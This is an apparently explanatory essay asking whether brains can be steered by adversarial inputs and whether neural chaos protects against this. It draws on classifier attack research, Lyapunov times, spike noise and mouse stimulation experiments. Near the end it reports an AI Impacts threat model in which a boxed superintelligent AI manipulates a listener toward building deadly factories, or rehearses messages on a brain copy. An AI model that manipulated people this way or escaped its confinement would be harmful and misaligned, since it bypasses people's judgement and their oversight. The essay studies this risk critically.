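# Whether human brains can be manipulated by adversarial inputs, and what neural chaos implies

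## The question and the ideas it rests on

The question is whether someone can reliably produce a chosen response in a person by controlling the images, sounds, words or rewards that reach them. An adversarial input is an input that its maker has searched for or computed to get a response the receiver would not normally give. The term comes from machine learning. Small, carefully calculated changes to a photograph can make an image classifier (a program that names the object in a picture) give a wrong name with great confidence, even though a person still sees the same object. A brain also turns images and sounds into responses, so people may have similar weaknesses. The worry is that AI systems could find these weaknesses and use them for manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of offering reasons and evidence.

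The link between chaos and "hacking humans" comes from *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It argues that adversarial attacks on people are less likely to work if a person's precise response to an image or text is inherently unpredictable.

Adversarial examples and chaos both involve small differences with large effects, but they arise in different ways. An attacker can exploit a classifier's sensitivity, whereas sensitivity in a chaotic system seems, at first sight, to keep the attacker from reliably predicting what an input will do.

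### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in total. From these, the classifier computes a probability for each possible class and outputs the class with the highest one. A perturbation is a change, usually small, to some or all of the pixel values.

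Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described the weakness in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a photograph x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel value in the permitted range. Because the exact minimum is hard to compute, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for l (a number that falls as the network assigns l more probability), and adjusted the weight to find a small r that still produced the wrong label. They used this method to make AlexNet, a leading network of the time, classify randomly chosen photographs as ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

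The gradient makes such a search practical. It lists, for each input value, how fast the output changes when that value rises slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train the network, computes all 150,528 of these slopes in one pass. The attacker nudges every value in the direction that helps the attack, recomputes the slopes, and repeats, trimming any change that exceeds the limit. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) explain that the search can have either of two aims. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct class, and any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack raises the probability of one class the attacker has chosen.

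Even a single step is often enough. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel value by the same amount, ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. With ε at 0.25, one type of network went from misreading about 1 percent of handwritten digits to misreading 89.4 percent, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. People can see a change that large but still read the digits easily. On photographs, the same method worked with an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

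The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget, and researchers measure it in two main ways. An L-infinity budget caps the change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 means that no value may move by more than 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. An L2 budget caps the length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Figures in the two norms are not directly comparable. In a tiny image of 3,072 values, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the standard L2 budget of 0.5 for images of that size.

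Gradient search needs access to the network, and nobody can run backpropagation through a living brain. An attack on a person that starts from a computer model therefore depends on transfer, which means that an input computed against one system also works on another. Transfer between networks is only partial. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations against one small digit-reading network and fed the results to a similar network of a different size. The second network misread 7 to 20 percent of them, depending on which of the two had been attacked. Some perturbations also carry over from image to image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single, nearly invisible patterns that change the label of most natural photographs they are added to and work across several networks.

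The standard defence is to train a network on adversarial examples. This helps, but the resulting "robust" models still make many mistakes under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, gets 93.6 percent right on ordinary images and 75.28 percent under attack at 8/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four leading robust models on larger photographs in a thousand classes. They scored 71 to 80 percent normally and 42 to 62 percent under attack at 4/255, half the budget used for CIFAR-10. Robustness also does not make a network see as people do. On images designed to make robust models disagree, each model did no better than chance at predicting which of two labels a person would choose, while the majority choice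 of other people was right about 86 percent of the time. This matters for transfer because robust models are among the best stand-ins for human vision that an attacker has.

### Why a computed change does more than a random one

Random noise of the same size does far less damage. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on a digit-reading network. Computed perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 made the network misread every image. Random noise with a distortion of 0.1 caused no errors. Noise of 0.3, about five times the computed amount, caused errors on 5 percent of images.

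A simple case shows where the gap comes from. Suppose a system adds up D input values, each multiplied by a weight, and responds to the total. Such a system is a linear readout. Write the weights as a vector w and the perturbation as a vector r. The total then changes by

w · r = |w| × |r| × cos θ,

where |w| and |r| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. An attacker who knows the weights points r along w, so that cos θ = 1 and the change is |w| × |r|, the largest possible for that length. A random perturbation points anywhere. In D dimensions the squared cosines between a vector and the D axes add up to 1, and since a random vector favours no axis, each squared cosine averages 1/D. The typical size of cos θ is therefore 1/√D. The computed perturbation beats the random one of equal length by a factor of about √D, which for 150,528 values is 388.

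A per-pixel limit on the change gives nearly the same answer. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, if the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight, the D small contributions add up and the total grows in proportion to D. If the shifts have random signs, most contributions cancel and the total grows only in proportion to √D. The ratio of the first total to the second is exactly √D if all weights have the same magnitude, and about 0.8 × √D, or 310 for the image above, if they follow a bell curve.

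Real networks are not linear readouts, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that the square-root rule also holds for curved classifiers, as long as the boundary between two classes is flat enough near the image. The paper also covered an intermediate case, in which the attacker picks the best perturbation using only m randomly chosen directions out of D. The change needed is then √(D/m) times the smallest that would work with all D directions, or 10 times with 1 percent of them. Measurements on four networks, using as few as 1 percent of the directions, came within about 10 percent of the prediction on average.

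An attacker can also benefit from an imperfect model of the target. In the linear case, if the cosine between the model's weights and the true weights is just 0.1, the perturbation has a tenth of the best possible effect, which is still about 39 times the effect of random noise. Only experiments can show whether any model of a human brain reaches even that level of agreement.

Researchers still dispute why trained networks have such exploitable directions. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the networks being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives evidence against that explanation, because the networks it tested were markedly less linear along the direction of a gradient-sign attack than along random directions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a newer explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.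 They estimated how many independent directions of variation there are among the images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network there were about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural photographs of the same thing. A region that extends along nearly every dimension of image space passes close to every image, so a small change to a picture of a dog is enough to make the network label it "cat". For the most robust networks, the number was about 250.

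People cope with random disturbances such as grainy photographs, static on a phone line and flickering lamps. Classifiers also tolerate random noise, so we can infer very little from this tolerance about how a healthy brain would respond to a small change that someone has computed.

### Chaos and the growth of small errors

Chaos is deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially while the motion stays within bounds. Deterministic means that the present state fixes the next one. Accounts of chaos usually begin with a three-equation model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz constructed in 1963. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* traces the popular image of a butterfly whose wingbeat sets off a tornado to this model.

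For small errors, the growth law is

error at time t = starting error × e^(λt).

The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The law describes average growth over the motion, and it stops applying once the error is as large as the range of the motion. By then a forecast is no better than a guess from past averages.

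*You can't predict a game of pinball* gives an example that needs only school geometry. A ball bounces between three round posts of radius R = 2 cm that stand L = 5 cm apart. Each bounce off a post multiplies any error in the ball's position by at least 2L/R = 5. At that rate, an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹² (about 244 million) in 12 bounces, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a post, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one.

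For a brain the relevant unit is time. Take a Lyapunov time of 0.5 seconds, so that λ is 2 per second, and suppose that someone knows the starting state to one part in a million. The error reaches the size of the whole range when e^(2t) = 1,000,000, which gives t = 0.5 × ln(1,000,000), or about 6.9 seconds. Better instruments help surprisingly little:

| Starting error (fraction of full range) | Time until the forecast fails |
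|---|---|
| one part in a thousand | 3.5 seconds |
| one part in a million | 6.9 seconds |
| one part in a billion | 10.4 seconds |
| one part in a trillion | 13.8 seconds |

Each thousandfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same 3.5 seconds. More intelligence or computing power does not change that, because the limit is what the forecaster can measure.

The half-second is an illustration, but it is close to estimates from brain recordings. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per bit for activity recorded during epileptic seizures. Each bit is a doubling of the error, so these figures correspond to Lyapunov times of about 0.4 to 0.7 seconds. Seizures are not typical brain activity, though, and researchers disagree about whether ordinary brain activity is chaotic.

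A chaotic system can be unpredictable in detail and still have predictable averages. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, use the weather as their example. Simulations become useless after about ten days, but historical records still give a fair idea of a place's weather in July. They add that in some chaotic systems the averages also shift unpredictably.

Chaotic amplification also differs from the amplification in a classifier. A classifier always gives the same output for the same image, and only rare directions of change have a large effect, so an attacker can find one and rely on it. In a chaotic system almost any disturbance grows, so thermal jitter and stray sounds can disrupt the effect of a deliberate nudge.

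### What "reliably" can mean

Suppose a stimulus raises the share of people who pick option A from 50 to 55 percent. Among a million people, that is 50,000 extra choices, which may be all that the stimulus's maker wants in an election or a market. But a randomly chosen person is still only 55 percent likely to pick A, and the maker cannot tell whose choice the stimulus changed. The average also does not show how the effect is spread, since a slight pull on everyone and a strong pull on a few can produce the same 5-point rise. Veerabadran and colleagues found a group-level bias of this kind in people who viewed subtly altered pictures, which falls far short of control of an individual.

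Causing any error is easier than causing a chosen response. For a classifier with a thousand classes, an untargeted attack succeeds with any of 999 wrong answers, while a targeted attack succeeds with only one. The difference is at least as large for people. Glare can make a driver misread a speed limit, but making the driver read 30 as 80 is much harder. Unpredictability also hinders targeted attacks much more, because someone who only wants to disrupt doesn't need to know what will happen instead.

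Chaos matters more the longer an effect has to last. With a Lyapunov time of half a second, errors grow by a factor of only about 1.5 in the fifth of a second that a glance takes, so chaos has little effect on a momentary misperception. An hour, by contrast, contains 7,200 Lyapunov times. Heninger and Johnson wrote that unpredictability would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain "precise, long-term control" over a person. A lasting influence has to rest on something that chaos does not disrupt, such as a memory or a habit, or else on repeated contact.

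It also matters whether the person notices. Threats and bribes steer people quite well, but openly, and someone who sees the attempt can resist it, walk away or warn others. Research on classifiers limits the size of a perturbation as a substitute for making it invisible, and "imperceptible" there means imperceptible to a human onlooker, not to the network being fooled. When the target is a person, the onlooker is also the target. An input that works must register somewhere in the nervous system, so "unnoticed" can mean either that the person does not see the change or that they see it without realising what it is for, as can happen with a schedule of rewards.

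## How the brain amplifies and damps small disturbances

Neurons, the cells that carry signals through the brain, affect one another mainly through spikes. A spike is a jump in the voltage across a neuron's membrane that lasts about a millisecond. Between spikes, input from excitatory neurons raises the voltage and input from inhibitory neurons lowers it. If the voltage stays below a threshold, it drifts back to its resting level and no signal leaves the cell. If it crosses the threshold, the neuron fires a spike, which travels to the synapses, the junctions where the neuron can release a chemical that shifts the voltage of the next cells. Close to the threshold, a very small difference in voltage therefore determines whether the neuron sends a full spike or none.

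Brain activity always varies slightly, partly because neurons signal each other by releasing a chemical, and this release often fails. It depends on a small number of molecules, which heat jostles at random. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates for large neurons in the fifth of the six layers of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet. An arriving spike triggers a release about 50 percent of the time in slices of tissue and about 10 percent of the time in a living brain. Any outside influence on a person acts on top of this random variation. How much the variation matters depends on whether it grows or dies away as it spreads.

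### One extra spike

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, measured how small disturbances grow in the rat barrel cortex, the area that processes touch from the whiskers. From voltage recordings inside single neurons, they estimated that one extra spike in a neuron produces about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it sends signals to. They also recorded inside one neuron and outside others at the same time, and detected a rise in the local network's firing rate after a single spike.

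If each of the 28 spikes triggered another 28, and so on, there would be more than 600,000 extra spikes after four steps. That does not happen, partly because the extra spikes also activate inhibitory neurons. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier work in which strong stimulation of one neuron in the upper layers recruited about 2 percent of the excitatory neurons nearby but about 30 percent of the inhibitory ones. An extra spike therefore changes which cells fire without causing runaway activity.

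The rest of London and colleagues' argument is theoretical. Stray spikes occur all the time, and each one spreads, so the voltage of every neuron must fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. They calculated that these fluctuations are 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts. That is large compared with the distance from resting voltage to threshold, which is about 13 to 30 millivolts in the fits to recorded neurons that Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) collected in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*. With that much noise, the exact time of one spike gives the next neuron very little information.

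London and colleagues saw two ways a brain could still compute reliably. It could use a rate code, in which the information lies in how many spikes a neuron or a group of neurons fires over some period, whatever their exact timing. Or many neurons could fire together and produce voltage jumps too large and fast for the noise to hide. They found very few such jumps in their recordings, so they concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code.

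The conclusion is reasonable but depends on how typical those recordings were. Dalgleish and colleagues include this experiment in a group done mostly under anaesthesia, which changes how the cortex processes its input. The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* takes the opposite view, citing recordings from living animals in which quiet periods alternate with large, brief changes in voltage, as one would expect if many inputs arrived together.

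### Chaos in model networks

An extra spike can trigger others without having a lasting effect. In a chaotic network, however, the disturbance keeps growing until the whole pattern of activity is different. Testing for this directly would require running the same brain twice from exactly the same state, with and without the extra spike, which is possible only in a computer model.

The standard model dates from 1988, when Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers showed that a large network with random connections turns chaotic once the connections are strong enough. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, use a version in which the input current h of neuron i changes according to

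dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j J_ij φ(h_j) + f_i.

The first term on the right makes the current die away. The second adds up the firing rates of the other neurons, φ(h_j), each multiplied by a connection strength J_ij. The function φ is an S-shaped curve that has a slope of 1 at zero and flattens on both sides. The last term is outside input, which is zero for now. The connection strengths are random numbers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of g/√N, where N is the number of neurons and g is the gain, which sets how strongly the neurons act on one another.

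When activity is weak, φ(h) is almost equal to h, and the network behaves like a linear system. A theorem about large random matrices shows that the fastest-growing pattern of activity then feeds back on itself with a factor of about g. The decay term subtracts 1, so the pattern grows at a rate of g − 1. If g is below 1, every disturbance dies out and activity falls to zero. If g is above 1, activity grows until it reaches the flat parts of φ, and in a large network it then fluctuates irregularly without settling. The largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the growth rate of small errors, is then positive.

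A few connections between real neurons are far stronger than the rest, so connection strengths do not follow a bell curve. Theory had implied that infinitely large networks with such connections are chaotic at any gain. In *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025) found that finite ones still pass from silence to chaos at a definite gain, which falls slowly as the network gets larger. These networks also stay near the border of chaos, with an exponent close to zero, over a wider range of gains than bell-curve networks do. Errors grow slowly there, so even a chaotic network can remain predictable for some time.

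These models describe firing rates and leave out individual spikes. Models that include spikes usually balance excitation and inhibition. Each neuron receives a lot of both, and the two nearly cancel. The neuron's voltage fluctuates and occasionally crosses the firing threshold, so the neuron fires irregularly and a small disturbance can determine whether it spikes.

Engelken and colleagues calculated Lyapunov exponents for balanced networks. The equation for their model neuron has an exact solution between spikes, so they could work out how much each spike stretches or shrinks a tiny disturbance. They multiplied these effects over a long simulation and averaged the logarithm of the growth. They then varied the spike onset rapidness, r, which measures how abruptly a neuron's voltage takes off after crossing the threshold. A more abrupt take-off makes each neuron less stable, and at low r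 the largest exponent rises roughly in proportion to r. After a peak, it falls as 1/r, because a neuron is highly sensitive only while its voltage is taking off, and a shorter take-off makes another spike less likely to arrive during it.

Beyond the peak, chaos becomes sparse, with long stretches of nearly stable activity between short bursts of instability that involve only a few neurons. The exponent also rose and then fell in a model of a full cortical column with 77,169 neurons and about 285 million synapses, peaking at r = 10. Fits to recorded neurons give values of r between roughly 10 and 25, so Engelken and colleagues propose that many cortical circuits work in the sparse regime. The irregularity of the firing stayed almost the same throughout these changes. Irregular spikes in a recording are therefore weak evidence for chaos, because a stable network can produce them too.

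Nolte and colleagues built a much more detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the complete state of the simulation and restarted it twice with different random numbers for the noise, which would be impossible in an animal. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, no measurable trace of the shared starting point remained.

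To separate chaos from noise, the researchers fixed all the random events and added one spike to one neuron. The runs diverged more slowly, but eventually almost as far. A tiny current that moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had the same result. When the researchers removed the feedback between neurons by playing each cell a recording of its earlier input, the extra spike caused only a brief disturbance, so the growth comes from the network rather than the individual cells. The number of spikes was much steadier than their timing. For most neurons, the count over one second varied far less than it would in a purely random spike train.

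### Evidence from living brains

Evidence for chaos in living tissue is clearer for small circuits than for the whole brain. AI Impacts, whose account mostly follows a 2003 review by Korn and Faure, describes a strong case in guinea pigs. Connected neurons in the inferior olive, in the brainstem, showed chaotic activity in which errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. That is about 30 to 100 times as fast as in recordings of seizures, where doubling took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so predictability depends heavily on the scale of observation.

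The retina provides the best-known case in people. A flash of light sets off a pattern of firing that takes a certain time to finish. AI Impacts reports the following sequence in the retinas of salamander larvae and humans when the flash repeats:

| Flashes per second | Response of the retina |
|---|---|
| below 9 | the same after every flash |
| 9 to 12 | repeats after every second flash |
| 12 to 15 | repeats after every fourth flash |
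| above 15 | irregular, and people describe the light as flickering |

This is period doubling, a standard route to chaos for a system under a regular push. At higher frequencies the retina has not finished responding to one flash when the next arrives, so each response depends on the one before. Theory predicts further doublings, to periods of 8 flashes, 16 and so on, at ever closer frequencies. For late doublings, each gap is about 4.7 times smaller than the last. If that ratio already applied here, the next two doublings would come at about 12.6 and 12.8 flashes per second, and an experiment with coarse frequency steps would miss both. Two doublings followed by irregular responses fit the theory well but do not prove it. The chaos here is also in the sense organ, and it doesn't stop people from recognising a flickering light.

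For the brain as a whole, most of the evidence comes from the electroencephalogram (EEG), which uses electrodes on the head to record the combined electrical activity of millions of neurons. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether normal EEG recordings are chaotic. Some found signs of chaos, but others produced similar signs from certain kinds of random noise. The usual test plots the signal against its own earlier values to reconstruct the underlying dynamics, which works well if only a few variables govern them. If normal brain activity is chaotic, it involves many variables, and a recording of realistic length doesn't contain enough data to reconstruct the dynamics. The disagreement may therefore be due more to the limits of the method than to the brain itself.

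Seizures, which flashing images can trigger in some people, give clearer evidence of chaos. During a seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire in sync, a few variables are enough to describe the signal, and the reconstruction shows a chaotic attractor, a bounded set of states to which the irregular activity keeps returning. According to AI Impacts, the measured Lyapunov exponent begins to fall minutes before a seizure starts. The best evidence for chaos at the scale of the whole brain therefore comes from a state in which ordinary perception and choice have broken down, so it is a poor guide to how predictable someone is while reading or shopping.

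### How input suppresses chaos

The models so far ran mostly without input, but a waking brain receives it constantly. In the random network of Zhao and colleagues, steady outside input weakens the chaos and, if strong enough, ends it. At a gain of 3, the irregular fluctuations vanish when the input strength (the standard deviation of the input f across neurons) reaches about 4.15. Strong input pushes neurons onto the flat parts of their response curves, where a small change in current hardly alters the firing rate, so disturbances shrink with each pass through the network.

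Random input can also suppress chaos. *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2026) simulated a random network that is chaotic without input and fed it white noise, which has no pattern over time. At a noise strength of 2 or more, the largest Lyapunov exponent was negative, meaning that two copies of the network that start in slightly different states and receive the same noise will drift together. The activity still looks irregular, but the irregularity comes from the noise. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (2026) cites older results of the same kind, including one in which a regular rhythm suppressed chaos more effectively at some frequencies than at others.

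Input can destabilise a network as well as calm it, as the flickering light shows. *Torus breakdown and collective chaos in heterogeneously forced excitatory–inhibitory neural populations* (2026) describes a model that is not chaotic to begin with. As periodic input to its inhibitory neurons gets stronger, the activity first combines two rhythms that never quite line up, then locks into a repeating cycle, whose period doubles repeatedly until the activity becomes chaotic. Applying the input at full strength to only a fraction of the inhibitory neurons had almost the same effect as applying it to all of them at that fraction of the strength. Whether an input stabilises or destabilises a network therefore depends on what the network was doing before and on the timing of the input.

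Nolte and colleagues tested a more natural input in their detailed model, using spike trains that other researchers had recorded in a rat's thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, while its whiskers moved. Connections from the thalamus made up only 7 percent of those onto layer 4 neurons and even less in the deeper layers, yet some neurons fired at nearly the same millisecond in every run. Two runs restarted from the same state in the middle of the stimulus still diverged about as fast as they did without a stimulus, but they did not end up as far apart, because the stimulus kept pulling both towards the same response. When the researchers removed the network's feedback, most neurons became less reliable, so the connections that amplify stray spikes also amplify the signal from the senses.

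Recordings from animals suggest the same, although the evidence is more limited. AI Impacts describes experiments on the rabbit olfactory bulb, the first brain area to process smell. The bulb's activity looked chaotic at rest but became periodic when a rabbit sniffed a smell it had learned, with a different cycle for each smell.

### Almost noiseless responses in layer 4

The strongest evidence that real neurons can fire with little noise comes from mice touching an object on purpose. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) trained mice to find a small pole with a single whisker. They filmed the whisker at 1,000 frames per second while recording from 31 excitatory neurons in the patch of layer 4 that serves that whisker. More than 70 percent of the spikes came in short windows just after the whisker touched the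 pole, though these windows made up only about 15 percent of the time the mice spent exploring.

Hires and colleagues measured variability with the Fano factor, which is the variance of the spike count divided by its mean. A purely random spike train has a Fano factor of 1. The result depended almost entirely on how closely they took the mouse's own movements into account:

| Spikes counted | Average Fano factor |
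|---|---|
| over the whole time the pole was in reach | 6.57 |
| in random windows of 38 milliseconds | 1.59 |
| in windows of 38 milliseconds after a touch | 1.37 |
| in the best 10 milliseconds after a touch | 0.73 |
| the same, comparing only similar touches | 0.54 |

Because spike counts are whole numbers, the Fano factor has a lower limit. For a neuron that fires at most once per touch, the limit is 1 minus the average count, and most of the recorded neurons came close to it. Most of the apparent noise in the first row came from the mouse touching the pole at different times and with different force.

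The Fano factor was close to 1 before a touch and dropped sharply after it. Part of this drop is arithmetic and isn't evidence that the stimulus quieted a noisy network. Before a touch, the average spike count in a 10-millisecond window was about 0.03, so the Fano factor could not have been below about 0.97, however little noise there was. After a touch, the responses were nearly as regular as they could be.

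These results need not conflict with those of London and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. London and colleagues measured how one stray spike affects the surrounding network. Hires and colleagues measured how precisely a firm touch, initiated by the mouse, sets the number of spikes in a layer that receives most of its outside input from the senses. Anaesthesia also adds slow waves of activity that an alert animal lacks. In layer 5, which receives input from many sources, Hires and colleagues could link only 24 percent of the spikes to touch. They suspect that much of the remaining irregularity reflects signals that nobody has tracked yet. If they are right, better measurements would make part of what researchers call noise predictable, though not the part caused by random failures at synapses.

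### Averages and attractors

A group of neurons can be reliable even when each neuron is noisy. Suppose that each neuron fires an average of one spike in a given time window, with a standard deviation of one spike, and that the errors are independent. The total from 100 neurons is then 100, give or take 10, an error of 10 percent. With 10,000 neurons, the error is 1 percent. AI Impacts points out that such averaging at some middle scale could keep random molecular events from affecting behaviour.

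Averaging works less well if the neurons make the same errors. If the correlation between any two of them is only 0.01, the error for 10,000 neurons is about 10 percent instead of 1 percent, and adding more neurons hardly helps. In the balanced networks of Engelken and colleagues, the average correlation shrinks in proportion to the size of the network, so averaging still works. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* cites shared errors as an objection to a pure rate code in real brains. In layer 4, though, the groups need not be large. Hires and colleagues simulated groups of neurons from their recordings and found that the combined spikes of 15 cells, counted over 10 milliseconds, were enough to detect 95 percent of touches.

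Pooling removes independent jitter but not a change that shifts many neurons in the same direction. Similarly, in an image classifier, a computed perturbation adds up while random noise mostly cancels.

An attractor, a state to which a system returns from many starting points, damps disturbances in a different way. A simple equation shows how. Let x stand for the balance between two options and change according to

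dx/dt = x − x³.

The system can rest at x = 1, which stands for one option, or at x = −1, which stands for the other. Two runs that start at 0.5 and 0.6 both move towards 1, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.0015 after three units of time. If a decision in the brain works like this, small disturbances have no lasting effect once the state is well inside the region that leads to one option.

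Near x = 0, the boundary between the regions, small differences grow. Two runs that start at 0.01 and −0.01 are 0.39 apart after three units of time and 1.94 apart after six, when they have ended up at different options. The growth stops once each run settles, so this is not chaos, but near the boundary a tiny difference still decides the outcome, as it would in a chaotic system.

### How few neurons can change behaviour

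Researchers can test in animals whether a disturbance in a small number of cells can affect behaviour. Dalgleish and colleagues gave neurons in the barrel cortex of mice a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser could make chosen cells fire, and a second protein that showed which cells were active. The mice learned to lick a spout for sugar water whenever they noticed the stimulation. Training began with bright light over the whole area, continued with dimmer light and then moved on to 200 selected neurons. When those 200 neurons were the target, the mice licked on 88 percent of the trials with stimulation and on 11 percent of those without it.

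The researchers then stimulated smaller and smaller groups, counting only the targeted cells that responded. In 11 sessions with six mice, detection began at about 14 active neurons (where the detection curve had covered 10 percent of its range), reached its midpoint at about 22 and levelled off at about 37. Each stimulated neuron fired about ten spikes, so the lower threshold corresponds to about 140 spikes. An earlier experiment by Huber and colleagues, which used diffuse light and a rougher count, had put the threshold at about 60 neurons and 300 spikes.

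Houweling and Brecht found that rodents could sometimes report the electrical stimulation of a single cell in the barrel cortex, which made the cell fire a rapid burst. Dalgleish and colleagues note that the effect varied widely in studies of this kind. Stimulating many of the cells had no effect, and the strongest effects came mainly from a fast-firing type that is probably inhibitory. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* explains how a network could respond to a single cell without producing bursts of its own. In that model, neurons that receive more connections tend to send out fewer.

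While the mice were detecting a few dozen active cells, the surrounding network was damping the added activity. The more neurons the laser activated, the more of their neighbours fell below their normal activity. Across all the recorded cells, the ratio of activated to suppressed neurons was 1.30 with stimulation and 1.24 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The local circuit thus kept its total activity steady, but it still passed the signal on. The number of activated target cells predicted whether a mouse would lick, whereas the activity of the surrounding cells had almost no predictive value.

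These thresholds are low, but they do not mean that a stray spike can change what an animal does. The mice had spent days learning that only this sensation earned a reward, and they got better with practice. Across two groups of mice, one tested on the same cells each time and the other on new ones, detection of small sets of neurons rose from 17 to 28 percent between the first session and the second, with no measurable difference in improvement between the groups. If single stray spikes were enough, the mice would have licked constantly. The experiments show that the rest of the brain can use a very small signal, but the researchers delivered that signal by laser, directly to cells they had chosen. It is not clear that any picture or sound could pick out 14 neurons in this way.

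### Reliable behaviour and close decisions

AI Impacts concludes that the brain can be inherently unpredictable on time scales of less than a second. Simulations by Nolte and colleagues strongly support this for the exact pattern of spikes. Behaviour can still be predictable, however. In experiments by Dalgleish and colleagues, mice responded to strong stimulation nearly nine times out of ten, although the spikes in their brains almost certainly never followed the same course twice. People likewise reliably answer to their names and stop at red lights. No experiment has traced the growth of a small neural disturbance all the way to a different human decision, or ruled out that this can happen.

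How much a disturbance matters depends mostly on how close the decision is. Suppose a person chooses option A whenever some pooled signal in the brain exceeds a threshold, and the signal varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. An outside influence then raises the signal by a tenth of its standard deviation. If the average signal was at the threshold, the probability of choosing A rises from 50 to about 54 percent. If it was three standard deviations below, the probability rises from 0.13 to 0.19 percent. In percentage points, the effect on the close decision is nearly 80 times as large.

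The mice's detection curve has this shape. Around its midpoint, each additional active neuron raised the probability of a lick by about 5 percentage points. Well above 37 neurons, another one made almost no difference. Averaging reduces the spread of the signal, which narrows the range where a small push matters but makes the curve steeper within it. A slight bias in the input, or the brain's own noise, can tip the choice of someone undecided between two similar products, because they are on the steep part of such a curve. The same bias will almost never change the choice of someone with a firm preference, who is on the flat part.

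## Whether an unpredictable brain can still be steered

The argument that chaos protects people from manipulation starts with individual spikes, but an attacker wants to influence behaviour. The argument therefore depends largely on how it connects the two.

### The argument from chaos

AI Impacts opens with a kind of story about superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than any human. The AI is locked in a box and can only talk. It says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a chain of events too intricate for people to follow and ends in factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts argues that no such plan could work because a chaotic process somewhere along the chain would make the next step unpredictable for any intelligence.

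Its argument about individual people has four steps:

1. At least some brain activity is chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of less than a second.
2. Even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would therefore stop matching the original within about a second.
3. An attacker therefore cannot rehearse on a copy, by trying many messages on it and sending the real person the one that worked best.
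4. Without rehearsal, and with a response that is inherently unpredictable, a precisely aimed image or text will often fail.

AI Impacts offers this as a reason to think people are less "hackable" than some fear, but it makes several concessions. The parts of the brain behind a given behaviour may not be chaotic. Even chaotic activity may have steady statistics, which would make some behaviour predictable on average. People can also predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place, which may work better than a detailed simulation.

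A system nobody can predict may still be controllable, but AI Impacts doubts that this allows much control of brains. It argues that a controller must make corrections of the same kind as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and make them faster than the Lyapunov time. If those disturbances begin with the random motion of molecules, complete control would require more than one correction per second and, at some places inside the brain, "precise microscopic inputs" that no picture or sentence could deliver.

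### Rehearsing on a copy

The first step is uncertain because researchers have not settled whether ordinary human brain activity is chaotic. Aceso Under Glass' *Applications of Chaos* (2024), a blog post on practical uses of chaos theory, grants that nobody can be sure a physical system is chaotic rather than just poorly understood. But it argues that reality is unlikely to be simpler than the idealised equations behind a proposed solution, so a plan that fails in the equations will probably fail in practice. This rule is sensible for any plan that depends on forecasting spikes, although a model that omits sensory input may be less orderly than a real network.

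The second step does not depend entirely on the first, because synapses fail at random, so a copy's detailed activity would differ from the original's even in a brain without chaos. If the brain is chaotic and errors double every half second, as in some seizures, a copy would need a starting error of no more than about one part in 10³⁶ to stay accurate for a minute. AI Impacts adds that no future instrument will solve the problem, because someone who could follow the heat motion of individual molecules could use that knowledge to break the second law of thermodynamics.

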